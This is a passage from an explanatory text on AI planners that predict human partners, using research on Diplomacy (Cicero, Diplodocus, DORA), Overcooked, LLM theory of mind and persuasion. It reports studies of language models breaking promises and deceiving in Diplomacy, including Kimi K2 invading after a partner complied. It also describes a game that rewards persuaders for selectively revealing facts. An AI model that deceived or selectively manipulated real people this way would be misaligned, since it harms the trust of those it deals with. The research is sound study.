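Suppose Austria asks Italy to send its army east and promises to help. On some scale of future success, Italy can expect 7 if both do as agreed, 5 if its army stays home while Austria does its part, and 3 if its army leaves and Austria attacks. Austria can expect 6 from attacking an undefended Italy and 4 from attacking a defended one. The bait is 7 − 5 = 2, so the offer is attractive to Italy. The switch is 7 − 3 = 4, so the offer is also dangerous. The edge is 6 − 4 = 2, so Austria would profit by deceiving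 Italy.

An honest offer could produce the same numbers, because most alliances worth joining leave each partner vulnerable to the other. The numbers measure Austria's opportunity to betray Italy, but not whether the person playing Austria would take it. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier that also takes the message as input.

They tested it on 1,000 of the messages Peskov and colleagues had collected, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. The one false alarm was a promise from Germany to Russia, which Germany kept even though it might have gained in the short run by breaking it. This is the kind of mistake to expect from a method based on incentives.

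On the same messages, the new classifier caught 24 percent of the lies, while the network built by Peskov and colleagues caught 17 percent. Only 26 percent of the messages the older network flagged were lies. A small language model took as input each message, the state of the board and Cicero's forecast of the sender's moves. It flagged nearly half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies. In a much larger collection of games between people and Cicero, human reviewers confirmed 73 percent of the new classifier's warnings.

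These results suggest that knowing what a sender stands to gain helps a great deal, but they don't show how well incentives alone would detect lies, since the classifier also used the text. Language remains useful when nobody has made a definite offer. Of the 61 lies that the classifier missed, 41 contained no proposal for specific moves, so it could not calculate a gain. But deceivers can learn to avoid any verbal cue that becomes well known.

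Both kinds of cue can also miss the warehouse's packaging supplier, who stops delivering because a price demand feels like a betrayal. She may lose money by stopping, and Wongkamjan and colleagues' method looks for people who gain by deceiving others, so it has no basis for flagging her. Her earlier messages would not contain signs of deception either if she fully intended to deliver until the demand arrived. To foresee her defection, a planner needs to know how she will interpret what it is about to do.

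### Acting on a weak warning

Even a fairly good warning system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 30 percent of a planner's partners will defect, and that the system flags 60 percent of those who will and 25 percent of those who won't. Among 200 partners, 60 will defect and the system flags 36 of them. It also flags 35 of the 140 who will stay. The chance that a flagged partner defects is therefore

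$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.25} = \frac{36}{71} \approx 51\%$$

A planner that dropped everyone the system flagged would lose almost one reliable partner for every defector it dropped. If only 5 percent of partners defected, the same system would flag 12 of the 20 defectors among 400 partners and 95 of the 380 others, so a flagged partner would have only an 11 percent chance of defecting. When defection is rare, a low rate of false alarms matters more than catching every defector. The classifier for Diplomacy missed three-quarters of the lies, but its warnings were usually right because it flagged only one of 920 honest messages.

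A weak warning can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap. In an earlier example, the warehouse could hold spare packaging at a cost of 4 to avoid a loss of 100 if a delivery failed. This is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 4 percent. With a 5 percent rate of defection, the chance is 11 percent for flagged suppliers and about 3 percent for the others, so the planner should hold spare packaging only for the flagged suppliers. Dropping those suppliers would be a much worse response, because 89 percent of them would have delivered.

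### How often language models break promises

A planner may also have to deal with AI systems that make promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. They tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 percent for Kimi K2.

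Another language model, GPT-4o, did the judging. One copy looked for promises in the messages. If it found several candidates, it kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared the promise with the model's next orders. A promise counted as broken if the model attacked someone it had promised not to attack, supported somebody else's attack on them, or simply failed to do what it had promised. Here are the percentages of promises broken, by type:

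| | Stay neutral | Defend or not attack | Join an attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 19 | 60 | 66 |
| Mistral Small | 23 | 29 | 78 | 76 |
| Qwen3 | 25 | 34 | 62 | 74 |
| Kimi K2 | 30 | 49 | 62 | 72 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models tended to break the promises that would have limited them most, though mistakes may partly explain the pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but it has to write a correct order to support an ally. In a wider test of such models, the game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of their orders as invalid. Invalid orders at that rate can't explain why the models broke two-thirds or more of their promises of support, but the models may also have forgotten some promises. According to their instructions, they would not see the full negotiations when they chose their orders and would have to rely on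 their own summaries.

The models' private notes could help separate betrayals from mistakes, because the models were told to write down which agreements they intended to keep, but the judge was given only the promises and the orders. The judge's reliability is also uncertain. On a sample of 50 messages, three runs of GPT-4o agreed 84 percent of the time, but this measures its consistency with itself, not whether people would agree with it.

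The game's standard instructions also encouraged the models to break their word by telling them to aim for world domination and "expand aggressively". The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often the same models would break a promise to a supplier. They may not predict what a model would do against a different opponent in the same game either. In one match, Kimi K2 demanded that a weaker model withdraw its armies, and invaded after the weaker model complied. In another, Kimi K2 gave Constantinople to a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, in exchange for a ceasefire, and kept asking for cooperation while o3 conquered the rest of its territory.

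## Planning systems that play with people

A planner that can foresee betrayal must still choose its own moves, and the quality of those choices depends on the accuracy of its predictions. Researchers have compared sources of predictions in games, where the final score measures how well each planner did alongside people. The two main sources are self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself without human data, and records of human play.

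### Why self-play is enough for chess

Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of this kind, there is a strategy that won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With enough computing power, suitable self-play methods can approach such a strategy without any information about people.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why cooperation differs from competition. In both games, an AI moves first and expects the human to reply perfectly. In the competitive game, the AI chooses the branch where the human's best reply would leave it with 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, where both players receive the same score, the AI chooses the branch where the best reply is worth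 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

A self-play agent can also fail with people who make no mistakes. Suppose two forklift drivers meet in an aisle. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and neither gains by switching alone. Self-play settles on one convention, but the training contains no information about which one people use. With ten such choices there are 1,024 combinations, and the staff of a real warehouse may use only one. More computing power doesn't help, because every combination already works perfectly among agents that share it. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents that trained together learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately guess.

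### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and deliver it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, split the recordings into two sets, and trained a human-imitation policy on each set. Such a policy is a network that reproduces the moves people made. One policy became the training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a human in tests.

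Agents trained by self-play, or with a small population of other agents, did very well when paired with agents trained the same way but far worse with the stand-in for a human player. The agent trained with the human-imitation policy did much better with the stand-in.

Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with only one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01). But the researchers had excluded 41 games, many of them because the person seemed to be testing the AI's reactions instead of cooking. When they included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

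The self-play agents' habits explain much of the difference. In one kitchen, the agent used only the top pot, while people used both. It waited for someone to deliver the soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. Self-play had in effect taught the agent to model its partner as a copy of itself, and this model predicted people's moves badly.

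The human model was a crude, behaviour-only model learned from a few hours of play at most, and it got stuck so often that the researchers added a rule to make it move at random. It was still a better guide to people than assuming that they resemble the agent. But it is dangerous for a planner to rely completely on a crude model. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that calculated nearly the best response to the human-imitation policy. It did well when its partner followed exactly that policy, but a slightly different partner could trap it in a loop for the rest of the game.

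Real people narrowed the gap between the agents by learning to work around the self-play agents' habits. For instance, they kept out of the way of one that always took the same route to deliver soup. The human model couldn't adapt this way, so an agent trained with it couldn't learn that people adapt.

### DORA and its private conventions

Diplomacy, the seven-player game of alliances, is a harder test because players both cooperate and compete. Most early research used a version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained a human-imitation policy on 46,148 recorded games. Their program, SearchBot, improved on this policy by looking one turn ahead and assuming that everyone would play like the recorded humans after that. In 116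 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, it averaged 26.6 percent of the points, compared with one seventh (14.3 percent) for an average player, and ranked 17th of 901 players.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, then tried to train a system, DORA, without human data. It began with random networks and learned only by self-play. On each turn it tried to approximate an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

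In a two-player version of the game, DORA was superhuman. Its score averaged 78 percent over 26 games against some of the best players, after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. In the seven-player game, a single DORA scored only 11 percent among six copies of SearchBot, but 23 percent among six copies of a weaker program that imitated people.

A single SearchBot among six DORAs did far worse than DORA had, scoring 1.1 percent, so DORA wasn't simply bad at the seven-player game. Each group played in a way that outsiders couldn't fit into. In Diplomacy, an attack often works only if one player's order to support it exactly matches another player's order to attack, so allies need the same expectations about who will attack and who will support. Even two DORAs from separate training runs were incompatible. One scored 7.5 percent among six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2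 percent when the roles were reversed.

DORA was also poor at predicting people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that DORA's highest-probability order matched the human player's only 29 percent of the time. On a similar measure, Gray and colleagues' human-imitation policy was right about 63 percent of the time, but a policy that only imitates experts plays much worse than they do.

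### Planning that stays close to human play

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, combines human imitation with planning. It starts with a human-imitation policy τ, which gives the probability that a person in each position would choose each action. It then assumes that every player wants a high reward but also pays a penalty for departing from τ. If π*ᵢ* is player *i*'s policy and π₋*ᵢ* stands for everyone else's, player *i* maximises

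$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

Here *u* is the expected reward. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the player acts exactly as people do and grows as the player favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty.

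Each player's best policy depends on the others', so piKL works out all the policies together in repeated rounds. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, give a simple form of the update. In round *t*, the program calculates *Q*(*a*), the expected reward from each action if the other players follow their policies from the previous round. It then computes a new answer and averages this with the earlier ones:

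$$\hat{\pi}_i^{\,t}(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i^{\,t-1}(a)/\lambda}, \qquad \pi_i^{\,t} = \frac{t-1}{t}\,\pi_i^{\,t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,\hat{\pi}_i^{\,t}$$

Suppose Austria can support Italy or attack it. In similar positions, people supported their neighbour 80 percent of the time and attacked 20 percent of the time. Supporting is worth 1 to Austria and attacking is worth 2. The odds of an attack are then (0.2 / 0.8) × *e*^(1/λ). A policy of always attacking has a divergence of log 5, or about 1.61, and the penalty is λ times that.

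| λ | Penalty for always attacking | Predicted chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.1 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 97% |

At a high λ, the prediction stays close to what people usually do. At a low λ, it approaches what would pay Austria best.

These figures are for the first round. In the second, the program takes into account that Italy, facing a probable attack, is more likely to defend itself. Suppose this reduces the value of attacking to 1, the same as supporting. The rewards then no longer favour either action, so the new answer is the human rate of 20 percent. With λ at 0.2, the average of the two rounds is about 59 percent. The program continues, and the policies eventually settle into an equilibrium in which every player does as well as possible after subtracting the penalty.

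The formula is closely related to the softmax rule from inverse planning, which assumes that people tend to choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. If τ gave every action the same probability, piKL would reduce to that rule with α equal to 1/λ. Using a human-imitation policy for τ improves on the softmax rule because the policy reflects people's particular mistakes and habits.

So piKL models more than behaviour. The anchor τ maps positions to actions without explaining why people choose them, but the reward term assumes that every player wants to do well in the game. This is a very thin account of anyone's mind, and the designers can take it straight from the rules. Even so, it can improve predictions. In chess, a related kind of search raised the share of moves that Jacob and colleagues' program predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for fairly strong players, but only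 from 51.1 to 51.3 percent for weaker ones. Search probably helps more in predicting strong players because they plan further ahead.

In Diplomacy, piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted people's orders about as well as imitation did and scored about 1.4 times as much as imitation. Compared with search without the penalty, piKL with λ at 0.001 scored more and predicted people better.

### Diplodocus in a tournament

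In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used piKL in self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. This let self-play find good strategies without drifting far from human conventions. The method also allowed for differences between players by drawing λ at random from a range, much as a type-based planner considers several types of person. Diplodocus used the lowest value for its own moves, so it modeled the others as playing roughly like people but put more weight on scoring points when it chose its own moves.

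The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one AI and six humans, who knew that an AI was present but not which player it was. Four AI agents played 50 games each. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo, a rating of playing strength that accounts for the quality of opponents. They averaged 27 and 26 percent of the points. DORA, another of the agents, averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd, although the same method had beaten top players in the two-player version of the game.

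A fourth agent, BRBot, was trained to find the best response to the human-imitation policy. It averaged 23 percent and came sixth. Bakhtin and colleagues think that such an agent learns to exploit blunders that the imitation policy makes but real people mostly don't. The tournament alone can't establish this, because the averages for Diplodocus and BRBot each have a standard error of 4 points. But in a larger set of games between AI agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 percent, and BRBot scored 18.

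Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus both as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Diplodocus's only goal was its own score, yet it appealed to the experts as an ally, apparently because it played well and followed conventions that people recognised.

### Cicero's tactics and its conversation

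Cicero, which Meta entered in an online Diplomacy league in 2022, added conversation to this approach. It learned from 125,261 recorded games, about a third of which included messages. Its human-imitation policy based its predictions on the board position and the players' messages, and piKL then adjusted those predictions to account for what each player stood to gain. A planning module chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them.

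In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a war with England. If England agrees, Cicero estimates an 85 percent chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90 percent confidence and prepares to defend itself. If England agrees but asks France to leave two territories unguarded, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

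Cicero predicted a sender's actions from what people usually did after similar conversations and from whether breaking the agreement would benefit the sender. It never explicitly judged whether a message was a lie. It did keep track of who could know what, so when it planned an attack with an ally, it predicted the victim's moves using only its own conversation with the victim. This partly represented the victim's beliefs, but Cicero had no built-in representation of trust, gratitude or resentment.

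Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the points over 40 games, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. Its developers acknowledged that it chose messages based only on the current turn's moves, not on how the conversation might affect a relationship later in the game.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, examined how much of this success came from talking. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, this time knowing they faced an AI. Cicero won 20 games, but that overstates its advantage, because its copies held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if they had been no better than the people. Still, Cicero ended with more supply centres on average than people did when playing each of the seven countries, from 4.1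 against 3.9 for Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 for Austria.

Language contributed little to Cicero's performance in games it played against itself. Its best form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Most of Cicero's wins seem to have come from its tactics, although these tests didn't measure how much its conversation helped against people.

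Wongkamjan and colleagues also built a program that compared what players said they would do with the orders they gave. By this measure, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.8 percent of its messages to people, while people broke one in 1.2 percent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of their messages to each other. These rates are rough because only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged in a test were real. Cicero's lower rate also isn't evidence of loyalty, because Cicero described the moves it was planning when it wrote each message but recalculated its plans whenever it sent or received another. It could therefore break a commitment without having intended to deceive anyone.

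To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the talks began. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient then made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People persuaded other people with 21 percent of their suggestions, while Cicero persuaded people with 11 percent. Predicting what someone will do next turn may not be enough to change their mind.

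However, some of Cicero's weakness may be due to how people treat an AI. Players could usually identify Cicero by the end of a game. They suspected 14 percent of its messages of being lies, compared with 7 percent of messages from people, even though it apparently broke its word less often. They also admitted to lying in about 5 percent of messages to Cicero and about 2 percent of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

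Any planner that learns from records of people dealing with people has this problem. Cicero could learn from its training data how a person responds when another person breaks a promise, but not how much less honest that person becomes when the other player is a machine.

### Learning about partners without human data

Later work on Overcooked suggests that a planner may be able to cooperate with people without human data, despite DORA's failure. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in a wide enough range of situations might learn more general ways of cooperating and recover most of the performance lost through self-play. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, cite a 2025 result that gives this idea some support. Self-play across many randomly generated kitchens produced agents that cooperated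 better with people, even though they had trained only with themselves.

Zhang and colleagues varied the partners as well. They trained several agents by self-play across many kitchens and saved copies of each from early, middle and late in its training, so the copies varied in skill. A new agent then learned to cook with all of them. It also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends on what the partner does next.

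Seventy-three people each played with this agent and five other agents in two kitchens. It earned the highest average score in both kitchens, although it had never trained in either and four of the other agents had. People also rated it the most adaptable. *Zero-shot* cooperation, which means working with a new partner without practice, had therefore become possible without any recordings of people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a similar result from a study with 40 participants, in which agents trained with varied, imperfect partners worked well with people.

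The new agent adapted to its partners' skill. A simple classifier could use the agent's internal state to predict whether an AI partner came from early, middle or late in training, and the predictions became more accurate as the game went on. In one position, the agent put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, since it could rely on the partner to add another. With a less skilled partner, it walked to a different pot and finished filling that one itself. Its estimates of people's skill loosely matched how much experience they said they had. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent represented general skill more than what a particular partner was trying to do. None of the agents it was compared with had trained on human data, so the study doesn't show whether such data would have improved the new agent further.

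An agent may also need a reason to model its partner at all. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained simple agents with a variety of partners in Overcooked. The agents had no special component for modelling others and were not rewarded for doing so. They still developed structured internal representations of their partners' abilities when they could influence what their partners did by controlling how the pair divided the work.

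The finding counts against the argument that a planner which values people instrumentally will leave their minds out of its model. These agents valued their partners only for the soup, but still learned about them because doing so helped the agents make more soup. However, the condition in the paper's title supports the weaker version of the argument. A planner that learns about people only when the knowledge improves its results in training may know nothing about a supplier's grievances if no grievance ever affected those results. Abilities are also easier to learn about than grievances, because they show in every move.

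Scores alone do not always show how people respond to such partners. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over successive games as they worked out a shared strategy, while human-AI pairs performed about the same throughout. Yet the people working with the AI seemed to increasingly prefer delivering dishes over putting onions in the pot. Another 2026 paper, *Beyond Partner Diversity*, proposes agents that steer their teammates and tests them in kitchens where no player can do well alone.

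### From Diplomacy to a packaging supplier

Diplodocus and Cicero are good evidence that a planner can succeed among people without understanding their reasons. Both did better than most human players, using little more than records of human moves and the assumption that everyone wants to win, while the humans could use their own experience of trust and betrayal. Predicting people must have helped, because DORA, which learned its tactics without human data, finished 32nd of 43 in the tournament Diplodocus won.

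It is less clear that the Diplomacy systems were good at predicting loyalty or betrayal in particular. The tournaments measured only points, and a player can win by choosing better moves while being deceived as often as anyone else. Overcooked doesn't test this ability, since both cooks share every reward and neither can gain by defecting.

The planners also had advantages in these games that they wouldn't have in the warehouse. The rules define success for every player, and tens of thousands of recorded games show how people pursue it. The games are also short. Cicero's lasted about two hours, and the players were anonymous, so nobody could repay a favour or take revenge in the next one. A system that considers only the current turn loses much less under these conditions than it would in a years-long business relationship.

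The packaging supplier shows what can go wrong without these advantages. Recall that 3 percent of suppliers stop delivering after a demand for a discount, but that the true figure for this owner is 10 percent, because she delivered at a loss during last winter's floods. Suppose that stopping would cost her $2,000. With τ at 3 percent, λ at 1 and rewards in thousands of dollars, piKL gives

$$\frac{0.03 \times e^{-2}}{0.97 + 0.03 \times e^{-2}} \approx 0.4\%$$

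The planning term makes the prediction worse here. It is calculated as if she wants money, so the cost of stopping further lowers the predicted chance that she will stop. This error would be less serious in Diplomacy, because the records include vengeful players and τ would reflect how often they attack even when it hurts their own position. It would also be less serious for the warehouse if it had records of many owners who had made a sacrifice for a buyer and then received a demand for a discount. With only one packaging supplier and no such records, the warehouse would need some other source of knowledge about people to get a better τ.

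## Language models: predicting people and influencing them

Language models might supply the knowledge about people that the warehouse lacks. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its training data include many letters, novels and arguments in which people explain why they stayed, left or broke their word. A planner with only one packaging supplier could describe last winter's floods to the model and ask how likely the supplier's owner is to stop delivering after a price demand. How much the answer would help depends on how well the model predicts people and on whether the planner can use a good prediction to make a good decision.

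### Predicting choices in experiments

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a language model trained further on written records of people's choices in psychology experiments. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), the model starts from a description of the experiment and its instructions, then produces one step at a time, adding each to the text before producing the next.

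*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives a figure for one experiment, the two-step task. A player picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to a different room, where the player makes a second choice that may win a reward. Suppose the first option usually leads to the left-hand room, but this time it leads to the right-hand room and the player wins. A player who repeats whatever won will pick the first option again, while a player who thinks about how the task works will switch to the second, because it leads to the right-hand room more often. Some people mostly use the first strategy, some mostly use the second, and some mix the two.

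The usual score for such predictions is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices. Centaur scored 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of about 60 percent (*e*^(−0.51)), compared with 50 percent for guessing between two options. The gain is modest, though part of the remaining error is probably unpredictable noise. When Centaur did the task itself, its runs differed from one another in much the same way as people do.

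Critics object mainly to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where the first choice leads, even though it reproduces the choices of people who do so. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition. Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people.

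If that is right, Centaur is a very good behaviour-only model, and a planner could still use it. The objection matters when the planner changes the conditions people face, because a model that fits recorded choices may not predict what people do under new conditions. Choosing between two options in a laboratory is also very different from a supplier's decision about a customer she has known for years.

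### Association, cause and planning

The same question arises about language models in general. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes associative theory of mind, which links signs of people's mental states to their behavior, from causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of that behavior. A planner with only the associative kind might have learned that owners who write "after everything we did for you" often stop delivering. A planner with the causal kind would represent the owner as believing that the warehouse owes her something, and could work out what would change if she stopped believing it. Planning theory of mind means using such causal knowledge during an interaction to choose how to change what the other person thinks. A planner that had it might ask the owner about last winter before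 deciding what to say about prices.

Standard theory-of-mind tests often don't distinguish attributing beliefs to people from predicting their behavior with a learned rule. For example, anyone who has learned that people look for things where they last saw them can pass the Sally-Anne test without attributing a belief to anyone.

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for signs of a single underlying theory. They invented two situations with the same logical structure. In one, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about the contents and likes one or both fruits. In the other, the box becomes a film that starts in 5 minutes, the basket becomes a film that starts in 90 minutes, and the fruits become action and romance.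 The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents and asked what the character would do.

GPT-4o did well on coherence, which means combining costs, beliefs and desires systematically. Its predictions agreed better with a rule-based model of human reasoning that used all three than with versions that left any of them out. The full model also matched GPT-4o better than a rule that always chose the box, even though the box is the right answer to the fruit problem 85 percent of the time.

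GPT-4o did much worse on abstractness, which means applying the same theory whatever the subject. If it used one theory for both fruit and films, its answers about the two should correlate almost perfectly. The correlation was 0.78 when it inferred what a character believed, but only 0.48 when it predicted actions, 0.39 when it inferred beliefs and desires together, and 0.18 for desires alone.

The last property, consistency, requires a model's predictions and explanations to fit together. If a model infers from someone's action that he likes romance films, it should also predict that action from someone who likes romance films. A mistaken theory can still be consistent, but GPT-4o's consistency was low.

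The two situations may be only formally equivalent. Waiting for a later film is a different kind of inconvenience from crossing a room, and people's own answers might also change. Muchovej and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's weaker agreement with the human model on films to the change from effort to time. But this change can't explain the low consistency, because the consistency test compares answers about the same situation.

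A review by Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describes another way a model can fail even if it understands belief. In 2023, Tomer Ullman altered a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". He made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still often answered as if the person would expect chocolate. In 2025, Pi and colleagues found that many such errors occurred because models failed to infer that people can see through a transparent bag. Many disappeared when they spelled this out. A planner may likewise mispredict the supplier because it knows too little about floods or cash flow, even if it reasons well about beliefs.

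GPT-4o is also an old model. Muchovej and colleagues tested a May 2024 version that November, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. But the results do suggest checking whether a newer model's guesses about what people want change with the wording. A planner that guesses suppliers' beliefs well but has this weakness would be least reliable about what suppliers want, which their loyalty depends on.

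### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A model can also predict someone correctly but fail to act on the prediction. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them by responding rationally to what they do. We rarely separate the two in people, because we expect someone who can predict what others will do to act accordingly.

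Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point and a loss cost 1. They measured regret, which is how much less a player earns than the best possible strategy would. If *r*ₜ is the player's reward in round *t* and *r*ₜ\* is the reward from the best strategy, the average regret over *T* rounds is

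$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Choosing at random gives a regret of about 1 per round. For comparison, the researchers included a simple program that counted the opponent's moves and learned which replies earned rewards.

| | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
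| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent's moves almost perfectly but played hardly better than chance. Random play is the safest strategy against an unknown expert, but a very poor one against somebody who always plays rock. Even when Riemer and colleagues gave the newer Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move, it had a regret of 0.24 per round.

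DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason step by step before answering, did the opposite, playing very well but predicting badly. Evidently a system can respond well without being able to state what it is responding to, so testing stated predictions may underrate some models as well as overrate others.

DeepSeek-R1 did much worse in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner. It predicted 89 percent of the partner's moves correctly but earned about 4.8 fewer points per round than the best strategy would have, while the counting program fell only 0.25 points short. To do well against tit-for-tat, a player has to consider how defecting now will change the partner's next move, and a player can predict accurately one move ahead without doing this.

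Riemer and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. People often solve it by taking turns, but GPT-4 did so only when a prompt made it consider its own predictions of the other player's moves.

Newer models have closed much of the gap between predicting other players and adapting to them, at least in simple games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used an inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Language models and 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own past choices had shaped the employee's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as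 people did, while GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model earned much less.

GPT-4.1 caught up with people when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. Its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, compared with 26.6 for GPT-5. Gemini's payoff also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so better prediction can't be the whole reason such prompts help. Without the prompt, GPT-4.1 worked in only 5 percent of rounds, which made it easy for the employer to exploit, so some of the benefit may have come from varying its choices.

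In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored above the human average against each of three algorithms. The algorithms reasoned to different depths about the other player, and the best reply is to reason exactly one level deeper. According to a statistical model of the players' choices, GPT-5 did this against all three algorithms, while people clearly did so only against the simplest. GPT-5's scores rose as its opponents became more sophisticated, whereas people's fell slightly.

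The comparison favours GPT-5 in some respects. People had three or four seconds to choose and no record of earlier rounds, while the models had no time limit and saw the last ten rounds. The opponents were also algorithms that followed fixed reasoning rules. A real employee may work less because inspections show distrust, just as players in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment gave less when someone imposed a minimum. The algorithm that played the employer in Sohail and colleagues' study had no such reactions for GPT-5 to predict.

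### Persuading a bot that only answers questions

Planning theory of mind is harder to test than prediction because a persuader can often succeed without it. A good general argument may convince people whatever they believe. Moore and colleagues therefore designed a game in which a persuader has to find out what the other player knows and wants.

The persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals, each of which affects three things the target may care about. The target doesn't know four of the nine facts about these effects. Two of the missing facts would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but if it learned all four, it would choose another. In an invented example, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target values safety, speed and public trust equally. The target adds a point for each one it thinks a proposal raises and subtracts one for each it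 thinks the proposal lowers.

| Proposal | What the target knows | What it doesn't know | Score at first | After the two helpful facts | After all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Raises safety | Raises speed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Raises safety | Raises speed and trust | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | Raises speed and trust | Lowers safety | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The persuader should reveal that A raises speed and C lowers safety, and then stop. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

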